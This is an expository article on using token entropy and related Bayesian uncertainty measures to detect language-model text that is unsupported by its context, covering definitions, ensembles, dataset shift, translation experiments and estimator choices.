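# Output entropy as a signal that a language model's text is not supported by its context

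## Token entropy, context and support

Output entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the words it could write next. Researchers use it, among other things, to flag text that a model may have made up, such as a date that appears in a summary but not in the article, or an answer that the document in the prompt does not support. Its main advantage is that it takes little extra computation. The model already calculates the probabilities as it writes, so the check needs no search engine or second model. Whether it works is harder to establish, and depends a good deal on what counts as "made up".

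A large language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, typically three or four characters long (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. The software then picks one token, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step with the longer text.

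The *context* is everything the model conditions on at a given step: the prompt, any document in the prompt and the text written so far. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, treat the model as a function that takes a context and returns a probability distribution over the next token. Training stores a great deal of knowledge in this function, so both the context and the training shape every distribution, and the probabilities alone don't show which of them made a token likely. This causes much of the difficulty in using entropy as a signal of support.

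### Token entropy

*Token entropy* condenses the distribution at one step into a single number. It is the Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory that is large when many outcomes share the probability and zero when one outcome has all of it:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v), \qquad p_t(v) = P(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $x$ is the prompt, including any document in it, and $y_{<t}$ is the text written before position $t$. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats; base 2 would give bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The maximum entropy is $\ln |V|$, reached only when the model gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 11.5 nats.

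Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the formula with a sentence about whether the Bank of Canada will raise, cut or hold interest rates. If the model gives "raise" a probability of 0.9 and the other two words 0.05 each, the three terms of the sum are 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150, and the entropy is about 0.39 nats. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is about 1.09 nats, just under the maximum for three options, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

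Token entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token the model writes, as *ARES* (2025), a paper on reasoning models, states explicitly. The written token has a *surprisal*, which is the negative log of its probability. Entropy is the expected surprisal before the token is drawn. If a random draw in the 0.9 case lands on "cut", the surprisal is about 3.0 nats, while the entropy is still 0.39 nats.

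An answer has as many token entropies as it has tokens. *Average token entropy* is their mean, for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens given $x$:

$$\bar{H}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

*Semantic Energy* (2025) describes this mean as a common estimate of the uncertainty of a whole response. *LProp* (2026) credits the measure to Fomicheva and colleagues in 2020, and distinguishes it from the mean surprisal of the written tokens and from predictive entropy. Predictive entropy concerns the distribution over whole answers, and estimating it usually requires sampling several answers.

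Mean token entropy can hide an invented date, which may take up only two or three tokens in a sentence whose other tokens are routine. If 38 tokens in a forty-token answer have an entropy of 0.1 and the other two have an entropy of 2.0, the average is 0.195, slightly lower than that of an answer with 0.2 at every position. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same objection, that averaging over a long sequence masks local signals.

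### What "conditioned on context" means

Token entropy depends on the prompt $x$ as well as the answer $y$. Feeding a model the same answer token by token after a different prompt can change the entropy of its next-token distributions. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) computes the mean token entropy of the same code with and without the task description in front of it.

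In the interest-rate sentence, the three words might have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 when the prompt contains no supporting document. If the prompt includes a news report in which every economist expects a rise, the probabilities might become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which lowers the entropy. A report in which the economists disagree could raise the entropy of a model that was confident without it. In information theory, conditioning never raises entropy *on average* over all the values the condition might take, but one particular document can raise it.

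Documents often reach the prompt through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search system fetches passages that seem relevant to a question and the model answers with those passages in its context. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, whose system searched 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia and predicted each token from the question, a retrieved passage and the tokens so far. The entropy formula stays the same, but $x$ now includes both the question and the passages. Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, compute this entropy over the first 30 tokens of an answer and treat a high value as a sign that the retrieved passages are not enough to answer the question.

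### Supported text and true text

Text is *supported* if it follows from the source the model was given, including as a paraphrase or as something a reader could infer. It is *true* if it matches the world. For example, a brochure might misprint the year the Eiffel Tower opened, 1889, and read "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. It opened in 1899." A model that describes the tower from this brochure can produce four kinds of sentence, because both supported and unsupported sentences can be true or false.

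| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the brochure** | The tower stands in Paris. | The tower opened in 1899. |
| **Unsupported by the brochure** | Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. | The tower is 500 metres tall. |

The sentence "The tower opened in 1889" also belongs in the lower left cell, but for a different reason. The brochure contradicts this correct year, whereas it does not mention the builder. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) states formally that being unsupported is a weaker condition than being contradicted, and that neither is the same as being false.

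The word *hallucination* covers three of the four cells, depending on who uses it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its use in language generation to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. As models became able to answer questions without a source, people also began to use it for fluent statements that are false. In the paper's example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-ended question answering might not, because it is true.

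The literature has not settled on either meaning. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness to the source. *FaithBench* (2024), a summarisation benchmark, notes both senses and adopts the same one as the survey. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but mentions the common alternative of text not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *HalluLens* (2025) proposes reserving the word for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data and calling everything else a question of factuality. That would be tidier, but papers on entropy use the word in all these ways, so readers have to check which meaning each paper uses.

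The choice between detecting unsupported text and detecting false text matters more when unsupported text is often true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had trained annotators mark unsupported spans in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They separated *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the article, from *extrinsic* ones, which add material the article does not contain. One system added the year 2016 to a story about the London mayoral election. The year was correct, and the journalist's own summary had added it too. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, so detecting unsupported additions would have been a fairly good way to detect false ones in those systems' summaries.

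That overlap probably shrinks as models learn more. Maynez and colleagues found that a larger share of extrinsic hallucinations were factual in the systems with the most pretraining than in the others. On one set of questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer. Clues in the documents may have helped with some of these, but the model presumably answered others from its training. A strict check for support should flag those answers even though they are correct.

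### The hypothesis and its two failures

Entropy might reveal unsupported text because a model should concentrate its probability on a few tokens when the context settles what to write next. If the context leaves the matter open, the probability should spread out, and whatever the model then writes is something like a guess. In Villani and colleagues' version of this argument, strong contextual constraints produce low entropy, and entropy rises as the constraints weaken, "as is expected during hallucination". However, their version starts with a model that is "well-supported by its training data", whereas a detector of unsupported text needs to track support from the document in the prompt.

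Entropy is most plausible as a signal of missing support in cases like birthdays. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it was known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. They did not report entropies, but a model that had no information about a birthday and spread its probability evenly over 365 dates would have an entropy of about 5.9 nats over the whole date. Stating the birthday in the prompt should bring that close to zero.

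The hypothesis can fail in two ways. One is *confident unsupported text*, where entropy is low but the context does not support what the model writes. A model with the misprinted brochure in its prompt may well write 1889 with very low entropy, because its training data repeated that year so often. Pesaranghader and Li point out that entropy is also low when the distribution peaks sharply around a wrong answer, so entropy does not reveal the error.

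In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this kind. They selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, slightly changed the prompt around them, for instance to a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model then answered wrongly. For each measure of certainty, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the certain side of the threshold. In Mistral-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, about a fifth of the wrong answers began with a token whose probability was 0.9 or higher. The questions came without source documents, so the result bears more directly on false text than on unsupported text. The measures also did not include average token entropy, but a distribution that puts 0.9 on one token will usually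 have low entropy.

The other failure is *hesitant supported text*, where the model spreads probability over several tokens although the context backs the answer. Often this happens because there are several good ways to say the same thing. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants. The sampled answers all named the industrial sector in different words, so an entropy computed over the wordings wrongly marked the answer as an error. *CrossHallu* (2026) suggests that uncertainty in Arabic text may reflect the variability of the language and its complex word forms. In long chains of reasoning, according to *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, high entropy often marks a point where several continuations are viable. Token entropy combines this *aleatoric* uncertainty, which lies in the task and would remain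 if the model knew everything relevant, with the *epistemic* uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, as in the birthday guesses.

Olufadewa and colleagues found both failures in their RAG experiment, along with the tendency that the hypothesis predicts. Among answers with an entropy below 0.6, 94% were grounded and 6% were not. Above 1.8, the hallucination rate was 72%, so 28% of the most uncertain answers were not hallucinations. The gap is large, but the test questions, drawn from financial filings, included misleading passages designed to trigger high entropy. Entropy may separate grounded answers from hallucinations less cleanly on ordinary questions.

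### Scoring a detector

Most studies compare detectors by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a cut-off first. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose five answers have average token entropies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1 nats, and the answers at 0.3 and 1.1 are false. The false answer has the higher entropy in four of the six pairs of one false and one true answer, so the AUROC is 0.67. Now suppose the same answers are scored for support, and the one at 0.5 is true but appears nowhere in the document. It and the two false answers count as unsupported. The unsupported answer has the higher entropy in five of the six new pairs, so the AUROC rises to 0.83 even though the entropies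 are the same.

Many published benchmarks have the same problem because they label an answer by comparing it with a short reference answer. This in effect tests whether the reference supports the answer, even when the benchmark is meant to measure truth. Valjakka and colleagues had a human annotator label 900 answers for factual correctness and found that automatic labels often disagreed with the human ones. Labels that approximated strict support by the reference erred mostly by marking factually correct answers as hallucinations. For most of the automatic judges they tested, changing the instruction to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness brought the labels closer to the human ones.

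## Origins in Bayesian uncertainty and shifted data

Researchers used entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs before they used it to detect hallucinations. A classifier trained on handwritten digits divides its probability among the ten digits even if the picture shows a letter, and its answer may look no different from any other. The letter is an extreme case of *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later given. Researchers hoped that the probability would spread out on such inputs, so that high entropy could serve as a warning. The reasons for that hope come from Bayesian statistics, but they apply to the average prediction of many models, whereas a language model's token entropy usually comes from only one.

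### Splitting the entropy

Training a neural network produces one setting of its weights, $\theta$, although many other settings would fit the training data $D$ about as well. A Bayesian analysis keeps all of them. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights, updates it on the training data to get a posterior distribution $p(\theta \mid D)$, and predicts an output $y$ for an input $x$ by averaging over the posterior:

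$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Plausible parameter settings give similar predictions close to the training data because they all fit the same examples, but their predictions can differ further away. The average of these predictions may then cover many outputs, even if each setting puts nearly all its probability on one. The entropy of the average should therefore rise on unfamiliar inputs.

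The trouble is that it also rises on familiar inputs that have several good outputs. To tell these cases apart, one can measure how far the individual settings lie from their average. The *mutual information* between the output and the weights does this:

$$I(y;\theta \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x,\theta)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x,\theta)}{p(y \mid x,D)}\right]$$

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the expression splits in two. The part with $\ln p(y \mid x,\theta)$ is minus the entropy of a single setting, averaged over the settings. In the other part, $\ln p(y \mid x,D)$ is the same for every setting. Averaging over $\theta$ therefore turns the $p(y \mid x,\theta)$ in front of it into $p(y \mid x,D)$, which leaves the entropy of the average prediction. Rearranging gives

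$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x,D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[p(y \mid x,\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The expected entropy is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the right weights, so it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information is the uncertainty that knowing them would remove on average, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, apply the same split to a single token by conditioning on the text written so far. Nobody can average over every plausible set of weights for a large network, so in practice a handful of models approximate the posterior.

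Suppose three models share a vocabulary of three tokens. A confident model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each.

| Predictions | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models give each token one third | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Each model is sure of a different token | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| All three models are sure of the same token | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

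If three models each spread their probability evenly over three tokens, their average prediction is one third for each token, and the total entropy is 1.10 nats. The average and the total are the same if each model instead puts nearly all its probability on a different token. But each model's own entropy is then only 0.11 nats, and the other 0.99 comes from disagreement between the models, which is the epistemic part of the total. When each model spreads its probability evenly, the tokens might be "big", "large" and "huge", and more training would not settle the choice. Models that disagree are more likely to be extrapolating. If all three put nearly all their probability on the same token, both the total and the epistemic part are low, whether or not the token is right.

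### From choosing experiments to deep ensembles

The epistemic term comes from a method for choosing experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's theory to measure the value of an experiment to someone who wants to learn about the world rather than make a particular decision. The measure is the expected fall in the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs about an unknown parameter. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) shows that this equals the mutual information between the parameter and the observations. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) points out that it is also the expected fall in uncertainty about the observation from learning the parameter, which is the form used in the split above.

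*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used that equivalence in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label. Working directly with beliefs about the parameters requires a new posterior for every candidate example and every label it might receive, as well as the entropy of a distribution over what may be infinitely many parameters. Calculating the entropies of the labels requires only the current posterior, and for a yes-or-no label this is as simple as calculating the entropy of a coin toss. The method, named Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, selects examples for which the average prediction is uncertain but individual settings of the parameters give confident predictions.

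They also explained why total entropy can be a poor substitute for mutual information. An older method, maximum entropy sampling, picks the example with the highest predictive entropy. Its designers meant it for regression problems in which the noise is the same for every input. The aleatoric part of the entropy is then constant, so total entropy and mutual information rank examples in the same order. In classification the noise varies, and the method can keep selecting inherently ambiguous examples for labeling. The noise also varies in text, because the number of acceptable next words changes from one token to the next.

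Applying the split to a neural network requires several plausible settings of its weights. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed how to get these with little computation from dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. They proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. In practice, this means leaving dropout on after training, running the same input through the network several times, and treating each run as a sample from the posterior.

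Gal and Ghahramani warned against treating softmax probabilities as a measure of confidence. The softmax is the last step of a classifier and turns raw scores into probabilities. Far from the training data, a single fitted function can extrapolate to an extreme score, which the softmax converts into a probability close to 1. They tested a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by rotating an image of a 1 through twelve positions. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5, and the last five as 7. Over 100 runs with dropout, the scores for the images classified as 5 varied so much that the probability of a 5 could be almost anything between 0 and 1, so a single run might well have given 5 a high probability.

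Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained the same network several times. Each copy starts from different random weights and sees the whole training set in a different order. The *ensemble* averages the copies' probabilities. They recommended five copies. When they trained the networks on digits and tested them on letters, the entropy on the letters rose as they added copies, much faster than it did as they added dropout samples. Dropout still gave some letters an entropy near zero. The copies' predictions agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, so even an ensemble may miss an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one.

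Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not regard their method as Bayesian. They warned that even exact Bayesian averaging may not be robust to a change of domain, because the true model may lie outside the family being averaged. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect high entropy on unfamiliar inputs but does not guarantee it.

### Uncertainty under dataset shift

Replacing digits with letters changes the inputs completely. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) also tested gradual shifts. They distorted photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. They rotated and displaced handwritten digits, tested a classifier of newsgroup posts on newsgroups it had not seen, and replaced a growing share of the values in a dataset of online advertisements with random ones. The methods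 they tested included an ordinary network, dropout, ensembles of ten networks, several other approximations to Bayesian inference, and temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data.

One of their main measures was *calibration*. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 0.8. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. Accuracy fell with growing shift under every method, and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell with it. These are the calibration errors over all the distorted versions of the two photograph collections, where a quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile:

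| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout and ensembles did about equally well at the median, and ensembles did better mainly in the harder cases. Temperature scaling worked well for small shifts but got worse as the shifts grew, which is unsurprising because the data it was tuned on no longer resembled the test data. On the advertisement data, it was slightly worse than no adjustment, with a median Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.391 against 0.385. Ensembles scored 0.366, but dropout did better than ensembles once more than 60% of the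 categorical values were random.

Ideally, a model's entropy rises as its accuracy falls, but most methods had very low entropy when a digit classifier received letters. The newsgroup classifiers came closer to the ideal. For most methods, their entropy was highest on sentences from an unrelated collection, lower on posts from unseen newsgroups and lowest on posts from familiar ones. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the unseen newsgroups, which are arguably the more realistic kind of shift.

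Ensembles did best on most measures, and an ensemble of about five networks gave most of the benefit. But Ovadia and colleagues also tested the methods on DNA from a mixture of known and unknown kinds of bacteria. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

### Copy-through in translation

These classifiers all choose one label from a fixed list. Malinin and Gales tested whether the same ideas carry over to models that write text token by token. They trained ten English-to-German translation models that differed only in their random starting points, and combined their predictions. They gave this ensemble ordinary English news sentences and four kinds of unfamiliar input, and measured how well various scores separated the ordinary sentences from the unfamiliar input.

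One score was the average token entropy of the ensemble's best translation. Another was a measure of disagreement that they introduced, called *reverse mutual information*:

$$M(y,\theta \mid x,D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x,D)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x,D)}{p(y \mid x,\theta)}\right]$$

Ordinary mutual information weights the outputs by each model's own probabilities, while the reverse version weights them by the ensemble's. The reverse version therefore becomes large when some model assigns almost no probability to an output that is likely under the ensemble. For the three conflicting models above, it is 1.98 nats, twice the ordinary mutual information. The AUROC results, in per cent, were as follows.

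| Unfamiliar input | Average token entropy | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of English audiobooks | 65.7 | 75.0 |
| English sentences with shuffled words | 82.2 | 96.5 |
| French sentences | 26.4 | 79.6 |
| German sentences | 39.8 | 89.2 |

The reverse mutual information used the five best translations of each sentence, but the number of translations explains little of the gap. With five translations, the entropy scores for French and German rose only to 27.1 and 40.8.

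An AUROC of 26.4 means that a random French sentence had a higher entropy than a random English one only about a quarter of the time. Malinin and Gales inspected the output and found that the ensemble was copying the foreign words with high confidence. English sentences usually have several good German translations, which raises the entropy, but copying leaves few plausible options for each word. A reversed score would have missed shuffled English, which did have a higher entropy than normal English.

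The low entropy was not exactly a mistake, because the source did determine what came next, though not in the way it should determine a translation. This matters for the hypothesis that entropy falls when the context supports the text, since a context can determine a model's output without supporting it in any useful sense.

Malinin and Gales ran a similar experiment on speech recognition, where entropy separated French speech from English audiobooks with an AUROC of 99.9% and disagreement added nothing. They attribute this partly to the richer input, since a recording also carries information about the speaker and the language, and partly to the task's low aleatoric uncertainty, since speech normally has one correct transcription. Summaries and open-ended answers are more like translations, which can be correct in many forms. Even in translation, though, total uncertainty was better than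 disagreement at picking out poor translations of ordinary sentences.

### Limits of ensemble uncertainty

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that predictive uncertainty is not enough even with an ensemble. Part of their argument is a bound. For $M$ equally weighted models, the entropy of the average prediction satisfies

$$A \le H[p(y \mid x,D)] \le A + \ln M, \qquad A = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x,D)}\left[\max_m \ln p(y \mid x,\theta_m)\right]$$

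For each output, $A$ takes only the model that gives it the highest probability, so averaging the models can add at most $\ln M$. Mutual information has the same upper limit, which is 1.61 nats for five models, whatever the input. In the example with three conflicting models, it is already 0.99 nats out of a possible 1.10, so somewhat unfamiliar and very unfamiliar inputs may get similar scores. Reverse mutual information has no such limit and is 1.98 nats in the same example. This could be one reason it did well in translation.

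A larger ensemble would raise the ceiling, but it would not help when every model extrapolates confidently to the same wrong answer, for example because they all learned the same misconception from the same data. Aldomà and colleagues write that an ensemble's uncertainty "quantifies disagreement among existing hypotheses, not ignorance about missing ones".

They also trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of digits. The digits had high entropy, but so did many of the CIFAR-10 images, so a threshold that rejected the digits would also have rejected many ordinary images. The epistemic part rose and fell with the aleatoric part and was not systematically higher for the digits. Aldomà and colleagues cite other image benchmarks in which aleatoric measures detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic ones, the opposite of what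 happened in translation. Although the split is mathematically exact, the two parts don't necessarily behave as their names suggest.

They propose modeling the input as well as the output, using the joint distribution $p(x,y \mid D) = p(x \mid D)\,p(y \mid x,D)$. The new factor, $p(x \mid D)$, measures *domain uncertainty*, or whether the input resembles anything in the training data. It would probably have flagged the foreign sentences, since a model of English source text should give French a very low probability no matter how confidently the translators copied it. It would help much less with the misprinted Eiffel Tower brochure, since a model can write unsupported text about a familiar kind of document.

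### One large model in place of the ensemble

A single language model has only one setting of the weights, so its expected entropy equals its total entropy and the mutual information is zero for every input. In the three-model example, someone who had only one of the models would measure 1.10 nats when all three spread their probability across tokens, and 0.11 nats when each puts most of its probability on a different token. The case with the most epistemic uncertainty therefore gets the lower score, because one model's output doesn't show that another training run would have produced a different token. Sampling many answers doesn't recover the mutual information, since they all come from the same distribution.

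Some of the lost information may still show up in token entropy. When a language model has no way of predicting a fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, it can learn to spread its probability over many possible answers. Standard training encourages this because it rewards the log probability of the correct token. This is a proper scoring rule, so predictions that match the true probabilities get the best expected score, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain. If the training text contains many birthdays that can't be predicted from the surrounding words, the best prediction is a broad one. But this incentive applies only to text like the training text.

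Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single CIFAR-10 networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium and large shifts. The ensembles' advantage therefore did not come simply from having more parameters. These networks were much smaller than today's language models, so the result is only weak evidence about how scale affects language models. The practical obstacle to using ensembles is that ten models need ten times the computation and storage of one.

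### The context as data

Even with the weights fixed, a model can be uncertain about what its prompt calls for. In *in-context learning*, the prompt contains a series of examples, each a question with its answer, and the model answers a new question in the same way. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, treat these examples as the data in a Bayesian analysis. The unknown is now the rule $f$ that connects questions with answers, and they assume that the model's prediction approximates an average over rules:

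$$p(y \mid x, D_n) = \int p(y \mid x, f)\, p(f \mid D_n)\, df$$

This is the predictive distribution from the start of the section, with the rule replacing the weights and the $n$ examples in the prompt replacing the training set. If the examples are consistent with several rules, the model's output distribution combines their predictions, and further examples should narrow down the rules.

A hallucination in this framework is an answer that is improbable under the true rule. For a small $\epsilon$, such as 0.05, each rule $f$ and question $x$ has a set $A(f,x)$ of likely answers with a total probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, and any answer outside the set counts as a hallucination. Since nobody observes the true rule, Jesson and colleagues average over the rules that the context leaves plausible. The result is the *posterior hallucination rate*:

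$$h_\epsilon(x) = \iint \mathbf{1}\{y \notin A(f,x)\}\; dP(y \mid D_n,x)\; dP(f \mid D_n)$$

Unlike entropy, this rate stays low when the rule itself allows many answers, because those answers are all in the likely set. It rises when an answer that is likely under one plausible rule is unlikely under another.

A language model does not provide its distribution over rules, so the procedure relies on a theorem by Joseph Doob, which shows that, under general conditions, infinitely many examples would identify the rule that generated them. The model extends the prompt with its own questions and answers, and the procedure uses the longer list in place of one plausible rule. It then samples answers to the real question from the original prompt and computes the log probability of each given the longer list. Answers whose log probability falls below the $\epsilon$ quantile count as hallucinations,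 and their share, averaged over many continuations, estimates the hallucination rate.

In one example, the prompt contains news snippets labelled World, Sports, Business or Science, followed by an unlabelled story about British canoeists. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, usually answered "Sports", but it sometimes answered "Olympics" or "Entertainment", and 25% of its responses were wrong. "Olympics" is a reasonable description of the story and is wrong only because it isn't one of the labels used in the prompt. "Hallucination" here therefore means something closer to unsupported text than to false text.

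Jesson and colleagues report that the estimate accurately predicted the true rate on synthetic data and the observed error rate of Llama-2 models on language tasks. The estimate assumes that the model behaves as if it performed Bayesian inference. They acknowledge this, and cite work by Falck and colleagues with several in-context learning problems where the assumption fails. The usual justification also requires that the order of the examples not matter. This requirement is reasonable for a list of labelled snippets, but the sentences of a brochure are not repeated draws from one rule, and it isn't obvious what a model should generate more of to find out what the brochure supports.

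## Computing the entropy of an answer

Two people can compute "the entropy of an answer" from the same model and get quite different numbers. One might use the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, and the other only those of the written tokens. They might also score one answer or ten, and add up the results or average them. These choices affect which errors the score can detect, so a published result applies only to the version tested.

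### Entropy or surprisal

Predictive entropy, the entropy of the distribution over whole outputs, is impossible to compute exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible outputs of twenty tokens. Malinin and Gales estimate it from $S$ sampled outputs in two ways. One averages the token entropies along each output, and the other averages the surprisals of the tokens in it:

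$$\hat H_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s} H_t^{(s)}, \qquad \hat H_{\text{surprisal}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{T_s}\ln P(y^{(s)}\mid x)$$

Here $T_s$ is the length of output $y^{(s)}$, and $H_t^{(s)}$ is the token entropy at its position $t$. The log probability of an output is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the formula on the right is a mean surprisal. With a single output, the formula on the left is that output's average token entropy. Malinin and Gales take the probabilities from an ensemble, but the same formulas work for one model.

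The two estimates agree in the limit because token entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token. Over many samples that share the same text so far, the surprisals at the next position average out to the entropy there. Adding up the positions gives the entropy of the whole output, by the chain rule:

$$H(Y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \ln P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t H_t\right]$$

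Strictly, this holds only for the sums. Once the sums are divided by length, exact agreement is guaranteed only if all outputs have the same length, because the length depends on which tokens are generated.

With few samples, the estimates can differ a lot. In the interest-rate example with an entropy of 0.39 nats, the surprisal is 0.11 when a sample contains "raise" and 3.0 when it contains either of the other words. The surprisals average 0.39 over many samples, but ten samples will all contain "raise" about 35% of the time, giving a surprisal estimate of 0.11. The entropy estimate is 0.39 however many samples are drawn.

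Malinin and Gales found that entropy was the worse detector of poor translations and transcripts. They sorted a system's outputs from most to least uncertain, replaced them in that order with human references, and measured how quickly the average quality rose. They summarised the result as a *prediction rejection ratio*, which is 0% if the uncertainty scores are uninformative and 100% if they rank the outputs perfectly by quality.

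| Task | Average token entropy | Mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 28.1 | 45.8 |
| English to French | 25.9 | 39.0 |
| Speech, clear audiobooks | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| Speech, harder audiobooks | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| Speech, recorded meetings | 57.2 | 66.8 |

Each score used only the system's best output. Malinin and Gales attribute the gap to entropy's inclusion of the probabilities of tokens the model did not write. In translation, many of those tokens are other good wordings, so they add noise. The gap is mostly smaller in speech recognition, which has fewer such alternatives. Surprisal was also slightly better than entropy at finding individual wrong words in transcripts.

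The translation result may slightly overstate how well surprisal detects errors. It measured quality with BLEU, which counts word overlap with a reference translation. A good translation in unusual words has high surprisal and low BLEU, so it is wrongly counted as an error that surprisal detected. The speech results don't have this problem, and surprisal still performs better there.

Entropy carries information that surprisal lacks. If the written token has a probability of 0.5, its surprisal is 0.69 nats whether the other half of the probability belongs to one alternative or is spread evenly over a thousand. The entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 4.15 nats in the second. Entropy is therefore the more natural measure of whether the context determines the next token, and surprisal of whether the written token was a good choice. A detector of unsupported text arguably needs both.

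### One answer or several

Scoring only the answer that the user will read takes the least compute. That answer is often *greedy*, meaning that the software picks the most likely token at every step. The estimators above assume that answers are drawn at random, which a greedy answer is not.

For example, a model might answer a question "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes" the rest of the answer is always the same, while after "No" the explanation varies, with an entropy of 3 nats. The predictive entropy is 0.67 nats for the first word plus $0.4 \times 3$ nats for the rest, or 1.87 nats. Adding up the token entropies of the greedy answer gives 0.67 nats every time, because that answer always starts with "Yes", whereas some sampled answers would start with "No" and include the entropy of the explanation.

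Malinin and Gales used *beam search*, which extends several promising partial outputs in parallel and keeps the best, rather than greedy answers or random samples. Beam search returns each output only once, so they weighted the outputs by their probabilities. Flattening these weights, which gives the less probable outputs more influence, helped detect unfamiliar input to the translation system but made detection worse in speech recognition. They suggest that the other translations were often as good as the top one and so carried useful information, whereas a second transcript is usually wrong.

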